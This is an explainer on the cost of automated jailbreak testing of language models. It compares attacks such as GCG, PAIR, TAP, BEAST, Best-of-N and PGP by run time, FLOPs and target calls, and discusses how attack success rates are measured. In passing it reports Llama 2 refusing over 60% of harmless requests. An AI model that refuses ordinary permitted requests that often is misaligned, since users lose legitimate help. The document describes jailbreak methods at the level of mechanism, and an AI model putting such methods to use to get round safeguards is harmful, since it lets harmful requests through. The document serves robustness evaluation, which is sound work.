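# The cost of testing language models against jailbreaks: run times of full attacks and of cheaper proxy tests

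## What an automated jailbreak test does

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse, such as a request for malware. Companies and independent researchers look for jailbreaks to test how well that training holds up against a determined attacker. Since 2023, programs have automated much of the search, but they are slow. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six common attacks on each harmful request, which took about half an hour per request on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Sending the request unmodified took about one second. Anyone with hundreds of requests to try on a dozen versions of a model has to decide whether the one-second test is enough, which depends on what the longer test adds and what they want to know.

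### One request, step by step

The harmful request usually comes from a public dataset. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 entries, 400 of them text only, and adds requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a passage of context. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is the smallest of the three, with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests help identify models that look safe only because they refuse so much. Llama 2, an open model from Meta that appears in nearly every study of this kind, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

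An attack turns the request into a candidate, meaning one adversarial input to try. The target model, the model under test, generates a response to it. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the response counts as harmful compliance. In the formal definition in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the response with the original request rather than the candidate, because the attack may have reworded the request beyond recognition. If the verdict is yes, the test records a success and stops. Otherwise, the attack produces another candidate and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Some attacks instead run their whole search before using the judge, guided by a numerical score, and submit only the final candidate.

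The measured success rate depends on the judge. Early studies checked responses against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models (2023)*, for example, followed Zou and colleagues in counting any response without a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" as a success. On 300 prompts and responses that three experts had labelled, Chao and colleagues found that such a rule agreed with the human majority only 56% of the time and flagged 64% of the harmless cases as harmful. Llama 3 70B with a suitable prompt agreed 91% of the time. A test's designers also have to define success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if, say, the resulting code has bugs, because it aims to measure the model's willingness separately from its competence.

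### Where candidates come from

Using a fixed template takes the least compute of any way to produce jailbreak prompts, because it requires no search. A person writes the template once, and it can be wrapped around any request. Success varies widely between models. The most popular template from a public collection worked on 90% of the JailbreakBench requests against Vicuna, a lightly protected open model, and on none against Llama 2.

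Best-of-N sampling uses random variations of a request instead of jailbreaks written by a person. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made small random changes to the request's spelling and capitalisation, and sent variants to the target until one succeeded or they had tried N of them. The method is black-box, meaning it requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs. It doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later variants.

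A second language model can do that learning. In PAIR, described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), an attacker model writes a candidate, receives the target's response and the judge's score, and revises the candidate using the whole exchange. By default, PAIR runs 30 such conversations of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 target calls (responses generated by the target model). TAP, described in *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), adds branching and pruning. The attacker model writes several revisions each round, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. Removing branching lowered the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. TAP still came within 12 points of 84% without pruning, but it needed nearly twice as many target calls.

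### Why searching over words is slow

The remaining families search over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Most of them are white-box, meaning they use the model's weights or internal probabilities. Their run time depends on two operations. A forward pass runs an input through the network and produces the probability of each possible next token. A backward pass runs from the output back to the input and produces a gradient, which shows how a small change to each input number would change the result.

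With images, a gradient is nearly all an attacker needs, because pixel values can change by small amounts. But each token in a text prompt comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only replace it with another entry.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced along with AdvBench, works around this by brute force. It appends 20 tokens to the request and alters them one at a time so as to lower a loss,

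L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the full input and y is a fixed affirmative opening to the response. The reasoning is that a model which has begun by agreeing will usually go on to comply. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 640,000 single replacements, far too many to test at every step. One backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of all of them. But the estimate holds for tiny changes, and a replacement is not a tiny change, so GCG treats the gradient as a source of suggestions only. It draws 512 replacements from the most promising ones, runs a forward pass on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. After 500 steps it has made 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward evaluations for a single request. Zou and colleagues call the forward evaluations by far the dominant computation.

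(Comparisons often set GCG's 256,000 "queries" beside PAIR's 90. The units differ. A GCG query scores a short text that already exists, while a PAIR query generates a whole response token by token, and PAIR has an attacker model to run as well.)

Other designs try to use fewer evaluations. BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), uses no gradient. It builds the added text from left to right. At each step, it extends each string in a small set with several alternative tokens that the target model rates as likely, and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. *ADAPT (2026)*, which adapts the same search to another purpose, explains that the search is fast because it needs no backward pass and because each forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the probabilities for its next token. With the settings that Beyer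 and colleagues used, 15 strings with 15 extensions each over 40 tokens, the search scores roughly 9,000 candidates.

*AutoDAN (2023)* uses a genetic search that starts from human-written jailbreak texts. It scores a population of variants, keeps the best-scoring ones, and recombines and mutates the others. It stops when the response contains no refusal phrase or when it reaches the round limit. *CRaFT (2026)* ran this search for 100 rounds with a population of 16, or about 1,600 scorings, and also used a separate language model to write the mutations.

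Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG on 445 requests, collected the suffixes that worked for 318 of them, and trained a language model to produce similar suffixes for any new request without running GCG again. The trained generator produces 200 candidates in about four seconds. The GCG runs and the training also take time, so the average time per request depends on how many requests the generator is used for.

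### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains at least one response judged harmful. The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the figure counts goals met and not attacks that work. An attack that fails 391 times on a request and then succeeds gets the same credit as one that succeeds immediately. (Usage varies. The formula in HarmBench averages over individual test cases, which gives the same number only when there is one test case per request.)

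So ASR has no meaning without the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

When p is 1% and K is 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues' method drew 392 responses per request, while GCG drew one.

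The average value of p does not determine the ASR over many tries either, because p differs between requests. Suppose a model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. Its ASR is 20% after one try and still 20% after a thousand. A model with a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try also has an ASR of 20% after one try, but about 89% after ten. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Over most of the range, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% while the ASR over 49 tries climbed, because more requests had moved from a near-zero chance of success to a small one.

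They then resampled 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at high temperature and got an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 attacks. This casts some doubt on how much the attacks add, but the judges were not identical, and the same paper argues that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. Hughes and colleagues, using 159 HarmBench requests, found that with 500 tries, random variants reached between 3.5 and 22 times the ASR of plain resampling on three commercial models. ASR also rose with the number of tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.6% for one unmodified request, 41% for 100 variants and 78% for 10,000.

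Token search shows the same dependence. By default, GCG submits only the candidate with the lowest loss, but a low loss is a poor predictor of success. Liao and Sun found candidates that had a low overall loss but left the model likely to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the response then continued the refusal. When they tried every candidate GCG had generated during the search, its ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 20% to 77% over 30 requests. On a set they had filled with difficult requests, the same change raised it from 1% to 16%.

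More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred would report at least one false success within 392 tries 98% of the time, if its errors are independent. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged response by hand for this reason. Even a real success may not be repeatable. When they sent successful candidates again, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming (2025)* proposes running each candidate several times to measure its individual success rate.

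### Tests that skip the search

A proxy test is a quick test used to predict the results of slower attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared the three main proxy tests, none of which searches over words.

Direct prompting sends the harmful request unmodified, takes one response and judges it. It needs no special access and works on any model.

Prefilling also leaves the request unchanged, but it starts the model's answer with an affirmative opening and lets the model continue. GCG uses its 256,000 evaluations to try to make the model produce such an opening itself. To prefill, the tester must control the start of the response, which is easy with an open model. Beyer and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models also allowed prefilling, but many hosted services do not. JailbreakBench excludes prefilling from its permitted attacks.

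An embedding-space attack avoids the problem of discrete tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts. A tester with white-box access can adjust these vectors directly by following the gradient, as with an image, instead of checking hundreds of word swaps at each step. The resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any words, so no user could type the attack. It is useful for what it may reveal about attacks that users could type.

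### Ranking, estimate or bound

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on which of three things the evaluator is after.

The least demanding use of a jailbreak test is to rank models, or checkpoints from one training run, by how hard they are to jailbreak. A proxy that gives 1%, 2% and 4% for three models whose attack success rates (ASRs) under full attack are 30%, 60% and 90% ranks them perfectly, even though it is useless for forecasting those rates. The Spearman correlation is the right statistic here because it compares only the order of the scores.

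Estimating a model's attack success rate (ASR) from a proxy requires more than ranking models does. Someone must have run both the proxy and the full attacks on a set of models, fitted a line or curve to the results, and had reason to think that the next model will follow it. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits. A proxy that returns almost zero for every well-protected model will tend to have a low Pearson correlation, even if it ranks models well.

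Testing cannot set an upper bound on how often attacks will succeed, because the bound would have to cover attacks nobody has tried. The ASR from any collection of attacks, fast or slow, is only a lower bound on the worst case (provided the judge is right). When Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models, every attack did badly against at least one model, and none of the models held up well against all the attacks. The JailbreakBench results for Llama 2 show how far below the worst case a measured ASR can be. Out of 100 requests, PAIR and the popular template succeeded on none and GCG succeeded on 3, while a fourth attack, which combined a hand-tuned template with random search over tokens, succeeded on 90.

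## Units for measuring an attack's cost

Security engineers call the effort it takes to break a system its work factor. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Trying them all by hand would take weeks, but a program that tests a million per second would take less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), but thought it applied only "imperfectly" to computers, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*.

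Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to jailbreaks. They give the example of one model that writes a defamatory article at the first request and another that refuses nine times before it complies. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% after ten tries, but the second took ten times the effort. They conclude that a defender should aim to make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile, rather than to stop every one. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, are warier of this defence. They argue that a model may look robust only because attacking it properly takes so much computation. The effort required by any known attack is also only an upper limit on the work factor, since someone may find an attack that requires less.

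Researchers have to choose what to count when they measure a jailbreak attack, because it may use the target model, an attacker model and a judge, each for different lengths of text. Password attacks, by contrast, are measured in guesses.

### Time, passes, calls, tokens and money

Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a run on a given machine. It is easy to measure and matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests the tester runs at once. BEAST, the gradient-free token search, has a one-minute limit, so a faster GPU lets it search more in that minute. When Boreiko and colleagues compared BEAST with four other attacks, they replaced the time limit because they considered it incomparable with the other attacks' stopping rules.

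GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one runs. Splitting a job across eight GPUs therefore doesn't make it appear to use less compute, but an hour on an old card counts the same as an hour on an H100. A count of forward and backward passes doesn't depend on the hardware, but it ignores how much computation each pass takes. For the same text, a pass through a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 times as much arithmetic as a pass through one with half a billion.

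Target calls and attacker calls count the responses that each model generates. Anyone can count them without knowing how the model works, but a one-line refusal and a two-page answer both count as one. Many papers use "queries" instead, a word with at least three meanings. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for jailbreak tests, defines a query as a forward pass. Ehghaghi and colleagues count one query per step of an attack, even when the step scores 128 candidates. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count every response the target generates, including each response to a batched request. A response of 250 tokens is about 250 queries by the first definition and one by the others.

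Tokens measure the length of text, and commercial providers usually charge per token, with a higher price for output than for input. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

A monetary cost can include every expense, from API fees and rented GPUs to the salary of the person who wrote a template. But the cost of the same attack can change suddenly if a provider changes its prices.

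### From tokens to FLOPs

FLOPs (floating-point operations) count the arithmetic steps in a computation. For a forward pass, the usual approximation is

C = 2NL,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The 2 is there because each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. One TFLOP is 10¹² operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses 16 TFLOPs to process 1,000 tokens.

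*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a fuller formula with a second term for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. Per token, this term is 2 × layers × context length × width. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so at 2,000 tokens of context the term adds about 3%. Most jailbreak prompts are short enough that the term can be ignored, but an attack that fills a very long context would take noticeably more compute than 2NL.

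The estimate also depends on which parameters N counts. Some researchers leave out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that this can bias estimates for small models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which Boreiko and colleagues used as PAIR's attacker and judge, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, so counting all of them makes the estimate more than three times as large.

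Researchers usually count a backward pass as two forward passes. The research group Epoch AI found backward-to-forward ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 the most common in ordinary training. About half of the backward pass's compute goes into updating the weights. GCG doesn't update the weights, so its backward pass probably takes closer to the compute of one forward pass. GCG also has 128 or 512 candidates to score at every step, so this difference barely changes the total.

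### What one step costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues give a formula for one step of each of three attacks. Their template attack, JailBroken, picks one of eight ways to disguise the request at random, sends the result to the target and has the judge check the response:

C_template = 2 N_M L_gen + 2 N_J L_J.

N_M and N_J are the parameter counts of the target and the judge, L_gen is the length of the target's response, and L_J is the length of the judge's input. The formula omits the prompt tokens that the target reads, although a role-play template can be longer than the response. Boreiko and colleagues count both input and output.

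PAIR adds an attacker model with N_A parameters, which reads and writes L_A tokens in total:

C_PAIR = C_template + 2 N_A L_A.

GCG adds a search:

C_GCG = (128 + β) × 2 N_M L_opt + 2 N_M L_gen + 2 N_J L_J.

L_opt is the combined length of the request and the suffix that GCG is optimising. The 128 is the number of candidates scored per step, a quarter of GCG's original 512. β is the compute used by the backward pass, measured in forward passes. Ehghaghi and colleagues set it to 3, which is the usual 2 plus 1 for GCG's other operations, such as ranking the possible replacements. Setting β to 2 or 4 instead changes the compute per step by about 1% for large models and 5% for the smallest.

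Suppose the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, GCG optimises 100 tokens, the target generates 250, and the judge reads 2,000. These lengths are within the ranges Ehghaghi and colleagues report. For PAIR, suppose also an attacker model with 7 billion parameters reads and writes 700 tokens.

| TFLOPs per step | Template | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and gradient | 0 | 0 | 210 |
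| Attacker model | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Target's response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Total** | **36** | **46** | **246** |
| Total without the judge | 4 | 14 | 214 |
| Target calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A GCG step costs about 7 times as much as a template step when the judge is included, and about 53 times as much when it is not. Both steps use the same number of target calls.

The number of steps also varies between GCG runs. Ehghaghi and colleagues used at most ten steps, or about 2,500 TFLOPs by these formulas. With the original 512 candidates and 500 steps, the search alone would take about 412,000 TFLOPs, some 170 times as much.

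Some of the totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues report are too low for their own formulas. They report that the template attack needed an average of 8.2 TFLOPs per request to reach 50% success against a target with half a billion parameters. Their judge has 8 billion parameters and would use 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens once, so 8.2 TFLOPs would be enough for it to read only about 500 tokens. Their appendix may explain part of this, since it says that the judge receives at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response. Perhaps the 2,000 is a number of characters, which would be about 500 tokens of English. In that case, the judge's share in the example falls to 8 TFLOPs, a template step uses 12, and the ratio between GCG and the template becomes about 18.

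A shorter judge input can't explain every discrepancy. The reported GCG total for the 8-billion-parameter base version of Tulu 3, an open model family, is 59.3 TFLOPs, but one round of search on that model should take at least 168 TFLOPs, even with the shortest prompts mentioned. The formulas are therefore a safer guide to absolute costs than the totals.

### The case for FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the choice of GPU, software and batch size can change an attack's run time by orders of magnitude without making the model any harder to jailbreak. FLOPs also provide one scale for measuring gradient steps, attacker calls and judge calls. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses FLOPs to compare four types of attack.

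Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, divided the attack's FLOPs by those used to pretrain the target. This allows for the fact that every step costs more on a larger model. Pretraining takes about 6N FLOPs per token, so if D is the number of training tokens, an attack that processes L tokens in forward passes uses

2NL / 6ND = L / 3D

of the pretraining compute, and the size of the model cancels out. The training data doesn't. Howe and colleagues studied Pythia models, whose developers used about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models, whose developers used 18 trillion. The same attack is a 60 times smaller share for Qwen2.5, however hard either model is to jailbreak. (FLOP counts can also simply be wrong. Howe and colleagues had to adjust their Pythia graphs by hand after finding a bug in the code that estimated them.)

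Ehghaghi and colleagues also argue that a ranking by FLOPs should hold for time, energy or money, because FLOPs convert into each through a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. This is the weakest part of their case, because the factor also depends on the kind of work.

A model generates a response one token at a time. At each step, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory, as the chip designer Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so each token takes about 5 milliseconds and a response of 250 tokens about 1.2 seconds. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. The text of GCG's candidates already exists, so the GPU can score many of them in parallel. An H100 can perform just under 1,000 TFLOPs a second at 16-bit precision.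 Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% for most of the networks it tested, and at those rates GCG's 210 TFLOPs of search would take 0.3 to 0.7 seconds.

Without the judge, the GCG step uses 53 times the FLOPs of the template step but could take as little as 1.2 times as long. Generating many responses at once changes the time ratio, because one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *AI Hardware Economics* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates that arithmetic, rather than fetching weights, limits speed once the batch reaches about 300, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token. With batches that large, the time ratio would move towards 53.

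FLOP counts are idealised, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may not reflect memory bandwidth, latency or how much of the work can run in parallel. Hardware analysts have the same problem, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. In the runs by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG took 3 to 10 GPU-hours and the other two attacks took 0.5 to 1.

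FLOP counts also exclude work done beforehand. Boreiko and colleagues point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as zero FLOPs. They give the example of PRS, which starts its random search from a hand-tuned template and suffix. One of its successful searches against Llama 2 7B took about 100 TFLOPs, less than half of a single GCG step in the table above, but that figure excludes the work that went into the template. They defend the measure by arguing that developers will soon patch known templates. That may be true of models still in development, but developers can't patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

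### The case for target calls

Outsiders don't know the parameter count N of closed models such as GPT-5, so they can't reliably estimate compute as 2NL. He et al. therefore use the number of calls to the target model as their main budget. Every black-box attack must call the target, while only some use an attacker model, and testers can count the calls exactly.

Their other reason is that providers limit access. An attacker can rent more GPUs to run an attacker model, but sending thousands of suspicious prompts from one account may trigger rate limits, warnings or a ban. A total in FLOPs doesn't distinguish computation on the attacker's own machine from calls to the provider, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can carry very different risks of these penalties.

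A count of target calls, by contrast, leaves out everything that happens before a prompt reaches the target. TAP's pruning, for example, saves target calls but adds calls to the evaluator model. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in a scenario, needed only about four target calls per request in tests by He and colleagues, partly because it checks whether each rewritten prompt keeps its harmful meaning and may call the attacker model repeatedly before it sends anything. He and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately, but neither count would include a GCG search on a copy of the model.

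The more useful unit depends on who is testing. An outsider with an API account may run out of calls long before running out of computation. Developers testing their own models and researchers using open models have no such limit, so their main constraint is GPU time. They also have the most to gain from replacing a half-hour test with a one-second test. Counting target calls would miss almost all of that saving when the slow test is GCG, because GCG by default submits only its final candidate.

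### What to report with a cost

Few testing tools record enough to reconstruct how much compute a run used. *AdversariaLLM* compares its toolbox with four others. Three of them, including HarmBench, had no budget tracking, and the fourth recorded only the wall-clock time of a whole run. The new toolbox records forward passes, time and FLOPs, and it measures the search for a prompt separately from the sampling of responses to it. Best-of-N uses most of its compute for sampling and GCG uses most of its compute for the search, so a single total would hide this difference.

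A run time is of little use without the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the numerical precision and the batch size. Batching can also change the responses. With a standard implementation, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token response in a batch as it did alone only 19% of the time, and a corrected version raised this to 71%. The toolbox with this correction also fixed bugs in how GCG converts between text and tokens, which raised its ASR by up to 28% on some models with the same attack, data and weights. Anyone comparing costs between papers therefore needs to know which implementation each one used.

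The stopping rule also affects how many tries an attack uses. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success, an attack that stops at the first success and allows at most ten tries will use about 4.5 on average. Against a model that never complies, it will use all ten. Attacks also stop on different signals. In the experiments by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG stopped when its loss fell below 0.05, PAIR when its judge's score reached 5, and PRS when the probability of one chosen token passed 0.99.

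Stopping at the first success requires judging responses during the attack. In the worked example, judging every step adds 15% to the cost of GCG but multiplies the cost of the template attack by nine. A report should give the judge's size, the length of its input and how often it runs. It should also state whether the attack uses the judge's verdict to choose its next prompt, as PAIR does, or whether the judge only scores the test. An attacker can avoid the cost of a scoring judge by reading the responses personally.

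One-off training should be reported separately, because its share per request depends on how many requests the attack is used on. In their survey of attacks, Xu and colleagues mark those that require training a separate model, including AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG's training data came from 445 GCG runs. Spread over 100 new requests, that is about four and a half runs per request, compared with one if GCG were run on each request directly. Spread over 10,000 requests, it is less than a twentieth of a run per request.

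Finally, cost can be measured per request or per success. An attack that uses 100 TFLOPs per request and succeeds on 20% of them uses 500 TFLOPs per success. Ehghaghi and colleagues' main summary figure is the compute needed to reach 50% risk, averaged over all requests, including those on which the attack failed. The compute per success at that point can be up to twice as high. If an attack doesn't reach 50% risk within ten steps, they record the cost as infinite, although an eleventh step might have been enough.

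## Measured run times of single attacks and whole test campaigns

Researchers who present a faster jailbreak attack usually compare it with GCG. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 2 7B with its usual 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. It took an average of about ten minutes per request over 100 AdvBench requests. Where they report this time, they don't name the GPU and say only that every method ran on the same hardware, but it was probably a data-centre GPU. A search of this size takes roughly 360,000 TFLOPs if the model reads 100 tokens per candidate, so one GPU would have to perform about 600 TFLOPs a second to finish in ten minutes. An H100 can do that, but an RTX A6000, a workstation card with a peak of about 155 TFLOPs a second, would need at least 39 minutes.

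### How fast BEAST was

Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on the A6000 and reported in February 2024 that it was 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. The gradient-based attack they ran was Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, although many readers will assume it was GCG. This AutoDAN, which has little in common with the genetic search of the same name, favours readable text and took over an hour per request on Vicuna 7B. Dividing a baseline of about 65 minutes by BEAST's one-minute run and by a longer run of 2.65 minutes would give the reported range.

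On Vicuna 7B, BEAST had an ASR of 89% after one minute, while the gradient-based attack reached 70% after more than an hour. BEAST runs faster but succeeds less often when its search keeps fewer strings at each step. With 3 strings it reached 66% in ten seconds, and with 15 it reached 98% in 2.65 minutes.

BEAST did much worse on Llama 2 7B, with an ASR of 9% after one minute and 12% after two. It was still the best of the four attacks in that time, but a tester would have learned little from any of them about how often a determined attacker could jailbreak the model. Results on three of the other five models were also uninformative, because those models complied with at least 93% of the unmodified requests.

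A fixed time limit also favours attacks that make progress early. The gradient-based attack had an ASR of 20% on Vicuna 7B after one minute and 32% after two, less than half its eventual rate. PAIR and the genetic version of AutoDAN were at a further disadvantage because their minute included calls to GPT-4 over the internet. Those calls also cost money, which a count of GPU minutes doesn't include. Attacking 50 requests with genetic AutoDAN under a two-minute limit cost $10.25, or about 20 cents per request. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison with these two attacks was not quite feasible.

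They generated five responses to each final candidate and counted a success if any of the five contained no stock refusal phrase. This generous definition seems not to have mattered much, at least on Vicuna, where human raters who looked at 50 of the responses judged the model jailbroken 96% of the time.

### Thirteen attacks on one model

Xu and colleagues published a broader set of timings, covering 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B. They recorded the average time and number of tokens per request, including tokens used by any attacker model. The table below combines these figures with the ASRs they measured on 200 HarmBench requests. The last column divides the time by the ASR, which gives the average time per success if the timed requests were typical of the 200.

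| Attack | What it does | Seconds | Tokens | ASR | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Reverses parts of the text | 10 | 2,400 | 19.5% | 50 |
| CodeAttacker | Presents the request as a coding task | 15 | 900 | 57.5% | 26 |
| CipherChat | Encodes the text | 30 | 3,900 | 20.5% | 145 |
| PAP | Rewrites the request persuasively | 48 | 13,800 | 39% | 123 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario | 48 | 5,700 | 66% | 73 |
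| Multijail | Translates the request | 106 | 1,800 | 47% | 225 |
| PAIR | Revises candidates with an attacker model | 112 | 74,200 | 37% | 304 |
| GPTFuzzer | Varies human-written templates | 121 | 16,000 | 23% | 528 |
| Best-of-N | Tries random variants | 127 | 28,800 | 11% | 1,158 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request and reassembles it | 283 | 13,700 | 15.5% | 1,828 |
| ActorBreaker | Builds up to the request over a conversation | 336 | 81,800 | 68% | 494 |
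| AutoDAN-Turbo | Draws on a library of attack strategies | 428 | 57,200 | 40% | 1,069 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Combines a template with random search | 668 | 444,000 | 97% | 688 |

The slowest attack took 69 times as long as the fastest. Slower attacks were only slightly more successful on the whole, with a Spearman correlation of 0.24 between time and ASR. CodeAttacker needed 15 seconds and beat nine of the twelve other attacks. But LLM-Adaptive, the slowest, was also by far the most successful. Anyone who stopped at the attacks that take less than a minute would have found a highest ASR of 66%, when 97% was possible. (Running all five of those attacks on each request would have found more than 66%, though the published averages don't show how much more.)

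An attack's token count predicts its run time better than its run time predicts its success. The Spearman correlation between tokens and seconds is 0.81, but there are large exceptions. For example, PAIR used 40 times as many tokens as Multijail and took about as long. Multijail processed only 17 tokens a second, which suggests that it spent most of its time on something other than running a model on a GPU, perhaps waiting for translations.

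LLM-Adaptive, which Boreiko and colleagues call PRS, is another attack whose run time is hard to predict from its amount of computation. Xu and colleagues attribute its resource use to gradient-based optimisation, but it uses random search without gradients. Processing its 444,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7,100 TFLOPs, which an H100 running at its peak would finish in about seven seconds. The attack took eleven minutes. That is slightly longer than GCG took in the test by Tan and colleagues, although LLM-Adaptive did about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. The hardware may have differed, but a likely reason is that GCG scores hundreds of candidates at once, while a random search that tries one candidate at a time leaves most of the GPU idle.

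Xu and colleagues do not name their hardware, so their timings can be compared with each other but not with those from other papers. They limited multi-turn attacks to 20 turns and otherwise followed each attack's original settings. However, the 127 seconds and 11% ASR for Best-of-N must have come from a much shorter attack than the one Hughes and colleagues tested, which tried up to 10,000 variants per request. With that many variants, 28,800 tokens would allow fewer than three tokens for each. If the limit of 20 applied to Best-of-N too, each variant took about six seconds, and running 10,000 in sequence would take almost 18 hours.

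The overhead that Xu and colleagues measure for AutoDAN-Turbo leaves out the many earlier attacks needed to build its library of strategies. Their formula adds up only the tokens and seconds used over the rounds of an attack on a request. They note that AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer tokens than PAIR, and think this is probably because of the library.

The timings may not carry over to other targets. LLM-Adaptive failed on every request against OpenAI's o1-mini, so it would use its whole budget each time. ReNeLLM, which is much faster, succeeded on 68.5% of the requests.

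### Preparation before the first request

Preparation can take longer than the attacks themselves, and authors often leave it out of their reported run times. Tan and colleagues found that their own attack, PGP, took about three minutes per request, compared with ten for GCG. They state that these times exclude any one-off preprocessing or training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) excludes the same steps in almost the same words. Two authors worked on both papers, so this is better evidence of one group's habit than of a convention across the field.

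PGP is for attacking a private model that someone has made by fine-tuning a public one. The attacker can study the public model but can't send prompts to the private one. Preparation has four steps:

1. Obtain several fine-tuned versions of the public model to stand in for the private one.
2. Search for prompts that jailbreak the public model.
3. Test which of these prompts also work on the stand-ins.
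4. Train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two groups of prompts apart from the public model's internal activations.

The attack then searches for prompts that the probe rates as likely to transfer. Tan and colleagues report that the fourth step takes two to three minutes on an ordinary processor, and they argue that an attacker can download the fine-tuned models for free. Their argument is reasonable for popular models, but someone still has to run the second and third steps. If the second step uses GCG, each prompt in the training set adds ten minutes.

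The number of requests needed to repay a one-off cost is

n = F / (t₁ − t₂),

where F is the time spent on preparation, t₁ is the time per request for the slower attack, and t₂ is the time per request for the faster one. PGP saves seven minutes per request. If the probe is the only preparation, it pays for itself on the first request. Suppose instead that the tester runs GCG 100 times to create the training set. That takes 1,000 minutes, and PGP breaks even after 143 requests. If the tester also has to fine-tune four stand-ins at two hours each, the number rises to 211. These last two figures are illustrations, but they show that the answer depends almost entirely on which steps count as preparation.

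Using fewer stand-ins takes less compute. Against a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions, PGP succeeded on 59% of requests with one stand-in, 65% with two and 67% with three. A tester who has to do the fine-tuning might reasonably use only two.

Time per request also understates PGP's advantage over GCG, because PGP's prompts transferred more often. On average across five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, 69.6% of PGP's prompts worked on both the public and the fine-tuned model, compared with 24.4% of GCG's. PGP therefore took about 4 minutes per success and GCG about 41, excluding preparation time.

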